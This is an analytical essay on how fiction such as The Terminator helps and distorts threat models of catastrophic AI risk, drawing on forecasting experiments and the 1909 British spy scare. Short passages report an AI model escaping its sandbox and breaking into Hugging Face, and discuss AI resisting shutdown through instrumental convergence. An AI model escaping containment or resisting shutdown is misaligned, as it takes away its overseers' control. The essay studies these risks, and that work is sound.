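# How fiction helps and distorts threat models of catastrophic AI risk

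## What threat modellers take from fiction

People who assess catastrophic risks have to describe disasters that have not happened, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. History gives them little evidence, so many borrow from novels, films and scenarios that read like fiction. Spies, generals and computer security officials have done the same. Some of these borrowings drew attention to a real weakness, and others led officials to pursue a danger that hardly existed.

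A recent borrowing came from *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film about a military computer network, Skynet, that starts a nuclear war. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July. In *James Cameron tried to warn us*, an Associated Press article, Kellman and Bahr (2026) began with Cameron's screenplay and moved on to the door-opening velociraptors of *Jurassic Park*, but told readers that Skynet itself was not at hand. The nickname evokes a plot in which one machine turns on its makers, but METR, an independent evaluator, found the next month that many AI agents had taken part.

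### Threat models, scenarios and templates

A threat model is a structured account of what could cause harm, by what route, under what conditions, and what would stop it. A scenario is one specific sequence of events, written to explore or test a threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety policy that uses both. The developer writes threat scenarios around the tasks an attacker would give to a model, and treats these scenarios as an essential part of the route to catastrophe, but not all of it. If tests suggest that the model could enable a scenario in a way nothing else could, the developer returns to the threat model and looks for remaining barriers between that scenario and the catastrophe.

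A threat model does not have to tell a story. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sorts the possible starting points of a catastrophe into harmful human use, organisational failure, competitive deployment and autonomous misalignment. An AI system is misaligned when its behaviour or goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. The paper separates these four starting points because they may need different safeguards. It also separates evidence about existing systems from extrapolation to future ones.

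A fictional template is a recurring story pattern, with its actors, motive, course and ending, that people reuse when they imagine a real threat. Templates are persuasive because of their narrative plausibility, meaning how believable a sequence of events feels as a story, as distinct from how probable it is. Adding detail can lower the probability of the whole sequence but never raise it, yet experiments on judgement have found that detail often makes a story easier to believe.

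AI risk analysts are more exposed to this confusion than nuclear engineers are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) recommends combining scenario building, which maps the causal path from hazard to harm, with risk estimation, which quantifies that path. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 did both by breaking a reactor accident into smaller events and giving each a probability. Analysts of catastrophic AI risk have become good at building scenarios but have few methods for quantifying them. They mostly convey their uncertainty in prose or by writing several scenarios. They may therefore have few ways to check whether a scenario is as likely as it feels.

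### Four uses of a story

A story can suggest a route to harm that the threat model lacks, and an analyst can then investigate it. The story need not be accurate, because the analyst keeps the idea only if it holds up under investigation. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) scorns Hollywood's robot uprisings but credits some science fiction with contributing greatly to the understanding of AI behaviour and its risks. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recommends *The Terminator* to policymakers as a thought experiment because the attack in the film comes before anyone in government understands what is happening.

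People also use stories to communicate conclusions they reached in other ways. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking officer in the US military, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". He meant that weapons might make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. The reference to the film made his point about law easy to remember.

In a rehearsal of decisions, the invented events matter less than how the players respond. A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which players respond to a scripted crisis as it unfolds. If players in an invented outbreak discover that nobody present has the authority to close an airport, they have learned something true about a real institution. A red team is a group that thinks or acts as the adversary; in AI, the term also covers groups that test a model for harmful behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*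 (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists red-teaming and scenario planning among the methods now in use for AI.

The remaining use of fiction is as evidence. This is the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, which treats invented events as observations of the world. An observation supports a claim when it would have been less likely had the claim been false. But a screenwriter was about equally likely to write Skynet's revolt whether or not real AI systems will ever revolt, so the scene should not change our estimate of how likely a real revolt is.

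Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, draw a similar distinction between causes for worrying more about a threat. New evidence is an "intrinsic" cause, whereas a film with high production values and winsome actors is an "extrinsic" one. They allow that an extrinsic cause can do good. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) raised concern about climate change, even though climate scientists do not take its abrupt ice age seriously. Their claim that Skynet's fame makes people worry too much about superintelligence is weaker, because judging how much worry is too much requires an estimate of how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and they expressly decline to give one.

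Fiction can also mislead people who use it for ideas, messages or rehearsals. A film may narrow a brainstorming session, or an exercise may prepare its players for the wrong crisis. But somebody can still check the idea or change the exercise. When people use a story as evidence, the story replaces that check.

In practice these uses overlap, and a rough way to separate them is to remove the story and check what support the conclusion still has. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an example. Its second part, which The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls a "sci-fi parable", follows one possible course of events. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks the evidence its title promises. They have a stake, since they were defending their own AI work against critics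 who say it will destroy the world. Still, it is fair to expect the book's argument to hold up without the parable.

### Why a film makes a poor starting point

Yudkowsky himself named the fallacy in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He recalls that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. Some people defended the habit, arguing that nobody was claiming the films were true and that it made sense to use the thinking science fiction writers had already done.

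Yudkowsky first argues that a novelist has to follow a single line through the future and fill it with particulars, while a forecaster can spread belief over many outcomes and admit ignorance about the rest. In his parody of a novel written as a forecast, the hero boards an alien ship and carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, with the last 5% going to outcomes too minor to list. Nobody could read a whole novel like that. An author can offer alternative endings, as the AI forecast *AI 2027* does, but two endings are still far from a probability distribution.

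Yudkowsky argues that when a question has a vast number of possible answers, nearly all the evidence needed to establish one of them goes into picking it out from the others, and comparatively little into settling whether it is true. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Suppose that the future shown in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would bring the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and ten more would take it above 99%. Someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the work of finding enough evidence to single out that future. The figure of 100 bits is only illustrative, but the reasoning holds for any question with a very large number of possible answers.

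People also recall fiction as if it were a historical case. Few viewers believe that a film shows the future, and Yudkowsky notes that the audience of *The Terminator* did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. Yet they ask whether very smart AI "led to" nuclear war in the film, as if the war had happened. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake when someone cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed. The novel showed only that Vinge had chosen to write it that way, which is weak evidence of what Vinge himself expected.

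Yudkowsky objects to using films even as starting points, not just as evidence, because they set the terms of the debate (who will win, us or them?) and stop people from using their own imaginations. This is a real problem, but it seems to me less an error of logic than a reason to collect many starting points and to write down some possibilities before anyone mentions a film.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that if films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overrate the futures that make good stories. He calls this "good-story bias". Films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct with no warning and no successor, because that would be dull to watch, but it may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots. Bostrom advises moving some belief from dramatic hypotheses to boring ones, which might also raise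 the estimated risk of extinction overall. He presents the bias as a supposition and does not measure it, so he gives the direction of the correction but not its size.

### The rogue-machine template

The template that matters most for AI is that of *The Terminator*, in which a massive AI becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) finds that most screen stories about AI failure follow it. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) reports a study by Saffari and colleagues of robots in the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDb. They found that 74 of the 108 AI robots they examined had a human shape, and that in the common plot a self-aware machine wants to survive and threatens the people who look down on it. Audiences know this plot well. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020)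 cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films.

Six elements make up the template, and each one suggests a question to ask about a real incident or forecast.

| Element | How films show it | Question for a real case |
|---|---|---|
| A single machine | Skynet runs the whole defence network | How many systems took part, and did they work together? |
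| Hostility or self-preservation | Skynet treats all people as a threat | What goal or instruction explains the behaviour? |
| Concealment | HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, secretly reads the astronauts' lips | Did the system hide anything, or was nobody looking? |
| Sudden revolt | Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. and attacks | Did the harm start at one moment or build up through small failures? |
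| Open struggle | People and machines fight a long war | Would anyone recognise a conflict while it was going on? |
| Human victory | Heroes defeat the machines | What exactly stopped the harm, or would stop it? |

Few stories have all six elements. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer imprisons humanity to end conflict, not out of hatred or self-defence, and in *Her* (2013), the virtual assistants leave most of their users better off. Considering the elements one at a time is more useful than using them to judge whether a forecast "sounds like science fiction".

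### Is AI risk like The Terminator?

Many people who write about AI risk reject the comparison with *The Terminator*. In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* that AI risk does not look much like the film, and that stories about robots who hate humanity had damaged work on the problem. She preferred to compare AI risk to the cigarette company Philip Morris.

The Effective Altruism Forum user skluug answered that the comparison with *The Terminator* is largely apt. Both the films and the serious concern start from the premise that people may build AI that is more powerful than they are and may not share their goals. Skynet fights people because it classes them all as a threat in the first film, and because its operators panic and try to switch it off in the second, not because it hates them. Researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence: a system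 with almost any goal has reason to resist being shut down, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In skluug's view, denying the likeness backfires, because listeners who hear "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then hear about machines killing everyone will think that they have misunderstood or that the speaker is hiding something.

skluug has the stronger argument about Skynet's motive. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* calls Skynet malevolent and contrasts it with the indifferent AI that worries serious authors, but the film lines skluug quotes describe self-preservation. The critics had stronger arguments about the rest of the plot, and skluug partly conceded in *followup on terminator*. One commenter pointed out that the films present androids as the danger, so viewers might conclude that the solution is not to build robot soldiers. Another noted that the films focus on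 a war people can win, whereas there might be no war to fight after an abrupt jump in AI capability. Others said that some AI catastrophes, such as mass surveillance, look nothing like the films, and that busy engineers might suspect that anyone making the comparison got the worry from the films. But Aryeh Englander reported that the comparison had made the risk feel more real to the people he spoke to, and had not made it seem less plausible. These are all personal impressions. One commenter proposed testing the messages on audiences, but the exchange contains no such test.

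So the likeness holds for the motive but not for the struggle or the victory. That is a serious failure for a threat model, because the film's ending shows what would stop the harm. But dropping the comparison doesn't supply a better answer. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that discussions of sudden loss of control tend to produce few concrete scenarios. Its own outline has a single superintelligent AI that creates bioweapons and builds drones, which is fairly similar to a film plot. If analysts don't describe how a loss of control would unfold, their audience will probably imagine it from films.

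### Four questions for every case

Spy novels, war games and AI forecasts differ too much to be rated with a single score, but the same four questions apply to all of them. What did the story add that the existing threat model lacked? What did it get wrong? Who checked it, and could they have rejected it? What decisions, funding or laws followed?

An event that follows a story was not necessarily caused by it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, describes the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* as part of a success, saying that they attracted a lot of public attention and that political support for asteroid preparedness arrived at about the same time. But before the films came out, people had seen news coverage of a comet striking Jupiter. Ord's account does not separate the films' effect from that of the comet, which, unlike the films, was evidence that such impacts happen.

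## Why a detailed story can feel more likely than it is

Adding detail to a sequence of events cannot make it more probable. For any events A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every future that contains both A and B also contains A. This holds even if A makes B almost certain.

Most people accept the rule in this abstract form and then break it in particular cases. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this mistake the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone. Its best-known example is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who studied philosophy, is outspoken and cares deeply about discrimination. Most respondents thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. When the researchers left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman",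 almost everyone got the order right. Respondents evidently understood the word "and", but feminism suited the description so well that the longer statement sounded more like Linda.

### The invasion of Poland

Experts make the same mistake about world events. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

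The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating. The forecasters therefore rated the more demanding forecast more than three times as likely. The gap was smaller for a similar pair of questions about American oil consumption, where they gave 0.22% to a 30% fall in consumption and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. In Canada, 245 students gave 2.2% to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

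In each pair, the longer version adds a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause had already occurred. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and this higher probability raises people's estimate for the whole sequence, even though the invasion itself is improbable.

They tested how much the link between the two events mattered by asking about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers asked about one man's heart attack and another, unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

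Adding a motive has much the same effect. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. 23% ranked the statement that he had killed an employee above the statement that he was a drug addict. When the first statement added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked it higher. The statement with the motive covers fewer possible cases, because it excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. In related problems, a motive raised estimates most when it was reasonable but had not already occurred to the reader. Fictional templates include causes and motives, which may be partly why people find them so believable.

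### Did the forecasters commit a fallacy?

A common objection to the Linda problem is that people may misread the question rather than misjudge the probability, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist because it appears next to "bank teller and feminist". This cannot explain the Istanbul result, because no forecaster saw both versions. It also cannot explain a problem in which people bet on the sequence of colours rolled with a die that has four green faces and two red ones. Offered red-green-red-red-red or the same sequence with one more green at the end, 63% chose the longer one, although it can win only if the shorter one also wins.

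A stronger objection is that the forecasters who read about Poland had received a hint. If the others had not thought of an invasion, their 0.14% may have been too low, and the higher average may have been closer to the truth. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which one was wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, but that does not settle the question either, because both groups thought the events very unlikely.

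This ambiguity matters for threat models. A scenario may inflate the estimate of a risk, or it may correct an estimate that left out a real route to harm, and we cannot tell which from the increase alone. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce the error, so their results do not show how common it is in ordinary forecasting.

### Imagining an outcome

Experiments on imagination avoid some of this difficulty because they can use outcomes that everyone already has in mind. Earlier researchers had found that people who explained a hypothetical event came to think it more likely, perhaps because explaining it made them think up causes for it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) proposed that an event might seem more likely just because it had become easier to imagine. The first of his two experiments, with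 97 undergraduates, used the coming US presidential election, which the students already knew either candidate might win. Students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would win than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning.

Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely or common something is by how easily it comes to mind. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this habit by asking people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing". The median answer was 13.4. When other people estimated how many would have "n" as their sixth letter, the median was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

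Imagining an event can change what people do as well as how likely they think it is. In a 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. The cable result is weaker evidence about perceived likelihood, since imagining a product may just make people want it. But it suggests that a scenario can affect a decision even if nobody treats it as a forecast.

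### Dividing a risk into parts

So far the stories have been single sequences. Threat modellers also make lists, and a list can distort judgement in a different way. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler described this in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

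P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Unpacking a description, or replacing it with a list of its parts, usually brings more evidence to mind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is judging whether a stranger died in an accident or of natural causes. "Accident" has a support of 2 and "natural causes" a support of 8, so the judged probability of an accident is 2 / 10, or 20%. If the question instead asks about "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", the list brings more cases to mind, and the support of its parts adds up to 3.5. The judged probability rises to 3.5 / 11.5, or about 30%, though the question covers the same deaths. If the question had listed specific natural causes instead and raised their support to 12, the judged probability of an accident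 would have fallen to 2 / 14, or about 14%.

Describing one outcome in more detail makes it seem more likely and the alternative less likely. For example, a report might list nine ways for a disaster to happen and then add only "or the disaster may not happen." There are usually just as many ways for a disaster to fail to happen (a supplier refuses an order, two conspirators quarrel, a machine breaks down), but few authors write them out.

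People might raise their estimates because they assume each item was listed for a reason. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People had no reason to read their own telephone digit as a hint from the researcher, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

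People also tend to underestimate the likelihood of whatever the list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed some branches, people should have moved all the missing probability to the category for other problems, but they moved only a small part of it. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. A threat model that looks complete may therefore make readers too confident that nothing else can go wrong.

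### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenarios on political experts as part of a much larger project. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that the experts did barely better than well-informed non-experts, if at all. The experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty, usually forecast better than those he called "hedgehogs", who interpret the world through one favourite theory.

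Scenario exercises can make experts' probabilities inconsistent, even though consultants claim that the exercises cure overconfidence by making clients imagine a wider range of futures. Tetlock had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account for Econlib (2006), each expert's probabilities for a complete set of exclusive outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. Tetlock's explanation was that as people followed Quebec's secession into ever more specific consequences for the other provinces, they found it harder to keep the remaining possibilities in mind.

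The foxes were swayed more than the hedgehogs, and foxes who specialised in the subject were the most susceptible. LeCompte, in a review that shares the book's title, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and grew as the scenarios became more detailed. An expert on Canada can supply plausible details that an outsider wouldn't think of. Foxes are also willing to take unfamiliar ideas seriously, which normally helps them forecast.

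This evidence avoids the main weakness of the Istanbul experiment, because probabilities that add up to 158% are certainly too high in total, whereas a higher estimate for one outcome may be an improvement. Whether the exercises made the forecasts less accurate is less clear. Caplan reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen and concludes that openness reduced accuracy, but LeCompte calls the evidence for this limited. Canada and Japan are also only two cases, and the higher probabilities for Canada's break-up would have looked more accurate if Quebec had seceded.

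Scaling the probabilities back to 100% does not necessarily correct them. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After reading several vivid scenarios of secession, the expert puts the chance of staying together at 76% and the total chance of the various break-ups at 82%. These add up to 158%, and scaling them to 100% gives 48% for staying together and 52% for breaking up. The chance of a break-up has more than doubled without any new evidence about Canada. Something like this seems to have happened to Tetlock's foxes. When he pointed out the inconsistency, the hedgehogs tended to go back to their original forecasts, while the foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

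### What people remember the next day

Decisions often come days or months after a briefing, so it also matters how long a story's influence lasts. In the experiments in *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023), people learned about hypothetical products from reviews and stated their beliefs both immediately and after a delay. Some of the information came as statistics about many reviews and some as a story about a single one. In the published version (2024), the average effect of the statistics on beliefs faded by 73% over a day, but the effect of the stories faded by only 32%.

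If a statistic and a story each move someone's estimate by ten points on Monday, at those rates the statistic's effect shrinks to 2.7 points by Tuesday and the story's to 6.8. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to interference. People mix up sets of figures because they resemble one another, whereas a story is similar to fewer other things in memory. Reminding people of the context in which they had seen a statistic helped them recall it.

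This does not always push estimates upwards, since people would remember a story about a harmless outcome just as well. But catastrophe scenarios rarely describe harmless outcomes. The number that should keep estimates down is usually a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen, whatever the details of the case. For rare disasters the base rate is low, so someone who remembers the scenario and forgets the number will overestimate the risk.

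Within those experiments, the stories were real evidence. Fiction is different because readers know that the events never happened. The closest test is *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), in which 1,500 people recruited online judged hypothetical companies. For each company, participants saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, either alone or with a short story that supported it. They then learned whether the verdict was about that company or a different one. If it was about a different one, it was worthless, and their estimate should have returned to where it started.

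Estimates stayed about 1 percentage point away from the starting value after a worthless verdict alone, and 4.2 points away after one with a story. The gap persisted when participants knew before reading that the information was irrelevant. Participants were also more confident after the irrelevant stories than after the bare verdicts, although their beliefs were further from the correct answer. About a third of the average effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them.

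The shift was only four points, and a company's reputation is a very different subject from the end of civilisation. Still, the result suggests that a warning such as "this is only a story" does not fully protect readers from the story's influence. When Musolff and colleagues replaced the favourable and unfavourable stories with more neutral ones, the extra effect disappeared. A frightening scenario may therefore distort judgement more than an equally detailed one in a flat tone.

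### What reduces the errors

Scenarios can still help people think about risks. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. LeCompte reports that in Tetlock's exercises, experts recalled their earlier forecasts somewhat more honestly when they worked through scenarios about past conditions.

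Changing the question reduces some of these errors. In one version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% with both changes. Counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. *Support Theory* likewise finds that the excess from unpacking is smaller when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities.

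This remedy is harder to use for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no 100 cases to count. An analyst can ask in how many of 1,000 years like this one the event would occur, but those years are imaginary. The other remedy, asking about each part before the whole, works for any event. It also addresses a problem that statistical training does not. Trained respondents avoided the Linda error more often than untrained ones when the question made the relation between the two statements obvious, but not when they saw only one of the statements. People who read a published scenario usually see only one statement as well, since nobody has asked them for the probability of the outcome without the story.

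Training can help if it teaches people to keep their probabilities consistent. In a forecasting project described in *Better forecasting*, participants received less than an hour of training a year, either in probabilistic reasoning or in developing scenarios. The scenario training taught them to consider best and worst cases and to make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. *Better forecasting* says the evidence that training people to overcome their biases improves their decisions is generally weak, and calls this project a rare exception.

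Some planners prefer to leave out probabilities and consider only what could happen and how bad it would be. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), who studied the use of fictional scenarios in security planning, find that this avoids some errors of probabilistic thinking but not all of them. Without probabilities, a planner also has no way to choose between two possible disasters when there is money to prepare for only one. Tetlock came to favour combining scenarios with forecasts. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports that he and the forecasting expert J. Peter Scoblic argue that scenarios give too broad a view of the future to be useful and forecasts too narrow a view. They propose writing several scenarios and then forecasting smaller events that would show which one is coming true.

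### Which errors go up and which go down

Overestimates mostly concern the sequence of events that someone has described. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of a specific route to disaster when it has a clear cause and a motive, and they overestimate the likelihood of change compared with things staying as they are. If they consider several such routes in turn, their estimates can add up to more than the evidence allows.

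People underestimate the probability of outcomes nobody has described. This is partly because they underrate missing branches, but also, according to Tversky and Kahneman, because scenarios favour outcomes that need a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. A plan with seven independent steps, each 90% likely to succeed, sounds promising but works less than half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A system with 100 independent parts, each with a 1% chance of failing, sounds safe, but the chance that at least one part fails is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The plan is easier to turn into a story, because no single part's failure in the system is significant enough to build a plot around.

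In a threat model, an attacker's elaborate plan or the chain of steps in an AI scenario resembles the first case, and the failure of a large set of safeguards resembles the second. Someone who has just read a gripping account of one attack should probably lower their estimate for that exact attack. They may also need to raise their estimate for harm by all the routes the account left out. The experiments do not show which correction is larger.

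## Spy novels in 1909 and the film WarGames in 1983

In 1909 a committee of British ministers and officials concluded that Germany was running an extensive spy network in Britain. Much of the evidence came from members of the public, who had been reading about such a network in novels and newspapers. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked his most senior general whether it could really happen. Both governments then changed their security policy. The committee had almost no way to check the public's reports, whereas the general could ask someone who already knew how easily spies got into other countries' systems.

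### Le Queux's five thousand agents

William Le Queux, a popular thriller writer, earned 12 guineas per thousand words in 1898, as much as H. G. Wells or Thomas Hardy (Laurie-Fletcher 2014, *On Their Majesties' Secret Service*). His novel *The Invasion of 1910*, which the *Daily Mail* serialised in 1906, described a German army fighting its way through England. The newspaper's editors rerouted the invaders through more of the districts where the paper sold well, according to the London Review of Books' *MI5 in the Great War*.

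Three years later, in *Spies of the Kaiser*, Le Queux turned from the invading soldiers to the agents who would prepare the way for them. The heroes are two young barristers who hunt German spies at places such as the new naval base at Rosyth. In the preface he wrote that Germany had over 5,000 agents in Britain. He said each one watched a district for £10 to £30 a month, and a travelling agent collected the reports and paid the wages. Le Queux said that he had investigated all this himself with a detective's help, and that he was presenting "the facts in the form of fiction" to avoid giving real names and dates.

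Readers of Le Queux's book could not tell what he had found out from what he had made up. It even prints a map of Rosyth with a spy's notes "translated from German". Simple arithmetic would have raised doubts, since 5,000 agents at £10 a month would have cost Berlin at least £600,000 a year. Le Queux also had a political purpose. In his preface, he calls the government's part-time Territorial soldiers a delusion and questions the navy's strength. Laurie-Fletcher argues that right-wing opponents of the Liberal government drove most of this literature.

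### The reports that reached the War Office

People were writing to newspapers about German spies before Le Queux's novel *Spies of the Kaiser* appeared. *The Failure of British Counter-Espionage against Germany, 1907–1914* (Hiley, 1985) cites a run of such letters in the *Globe* in the spring of 1907. In February 1909 the *Weekly News*, a penny paper with a large circulation in the industrial north, published an article on foreign spies in Britain, and two weeks later it began to serialise the novel. Other kinds of publicity also prompted letters. The naval writer F. T. Jane kidnapped a German in Portsmouth and left him in the Duke of Bedford's animal park at Woburn. Dozens of letters about suspicious Germans followed, according to Marshall's *Memories of a master spycatcher*, which draws on her grandfather's papers.

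Her grandfather was Colonel James Edmonds, who ran MO5, the War Office section responsible for catching spies. *Early secret agents* (Knightley, 1993) reports that he had two staff and £200 a year. Edmonds, who spoke fluent German, had his own suspicions. At a hotel in Dover, he had recognised the head waiter as an artillery captain he had once met in Metz. The man disappeared after Edmonds spoke to him.

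Edmonds collected reports from the public and the police and marked them on a map, which showed 103 suspicious incidents by January 1909. By March he also had a catalogue of 76 cases, which varied greatly in quality. Hiley found that one entry's only source was an article in the *Morning Post*, and that the police doubted the credibility of a man in another. But the catalogue also included Franz Losel, a photographer at the naval town of Sheerness, who had appeared in court for spying in 1905.

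Edmonds dated five of the 76 cases to 1907, 47 to 1908 and 24 to the first three months of 1909. This increase was poor evidence of a growing threat. More spies might have been arriving, but the number of cases would also have risen if the number of spies had stayed the same while newspapers and novelists taught more people to look for them.

How much came directly from Le Queux is harder to establish. Knightley writes that Le Queux gave Edmonds a list of fictional cases he had prepared for *Spies of the Kaiser*, and that this list changed the committee's mood. Knightley cites no source, though Marshall repeated the claim without disputing it. Le Queux always maintained that his cases were real. Without relying on any one list, the historian Christopher Andrew writes more broadly in *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau* that most of the spies who persuaded the government were figments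 of the media and popular imagination.

### The subcommittee of 1909

In March 1909 the Prime Minister, Herbert Asquith, appointed a subcommittee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main body for defence policy. The subcommittee's chairman was Richard Haldane, the Secretary of State for War, who had openly scorned the spy scare. When a member of parliament once asked him about the 66,000 German soldiers supposedly hiding in England and the 50,000 rifles supposedly in cellars near Charing Cross, Haldane thanked him for such a good example of the ludicrous stories going round.

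The members heard Edmonds's evidence on 30 March, and some were sceptical. Lord Esher asked Edmonds whether he was worried about the large number of German waiters in the country. Knightley takes the question as sarcasm. When the War Office produced a letter in which a German officer begged his girlfriend in Bournemouth to flee before the invasion, Haldane suggested that the man might be trafficking women. As late as July, Haldane suspected that the French had forged a set of German plans that Edmonds took seriously.

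The subcommittee nevertheless accepted Edmonds's main claim. Jeffery's *MI6*, the official history of the Secret Intelligence Service, quotes the subcommittee's conclusion that Edmonds's evidence "left no doubt" that an extensive system of German espionage existed. The subcommittee also found that Britain had no organisation for "accurately determining its extent or objectives". The second finding undermines the first, because the subcommittee could not be certain that the system was extensive if Britain had no means of measuring it accurately.

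The members could have made a more modest case for the same decision. Edmonds told them that Germany had a well-organised secret service, and the two countries were competing to build battleships, so it was reasonable to expect some spying. That was enough to justify a small office to find out how much there was. In April a smaller group drew up a plan for such an office, at a cost of a little over £2,000 a year. The office would work with the police to investigate foreign spies in Britain, deal with foreigners who had secrets to sell, and run an agent on the Continent.

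The Secret Service Bureau opened in October 1909 with two officers. Captain Vernon Kell was responsible for catching spies at home and Commander Mansfield Cumming for gathering intelligence abroad, and their halves of the bureau became MI5 and MI6 respectively. Le Queux's stories had little to do with the need for Cumming's work, since the Admiralty and the War Office lacked good information about German dockyards.

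### How many spies there were

The bureau found no German spies in its first two years, according to the London Review of Books article. In September 1910 the authorities arrested Siegfried Helm, a German who had sketched Portsmouth's obsolete land defences. The bureau had never heard of him, and he had no connection with German intelligence. Jeffery calls the fears of secret German networks "wildly overblown" and writes that there were no legions of spies and saboteurs.

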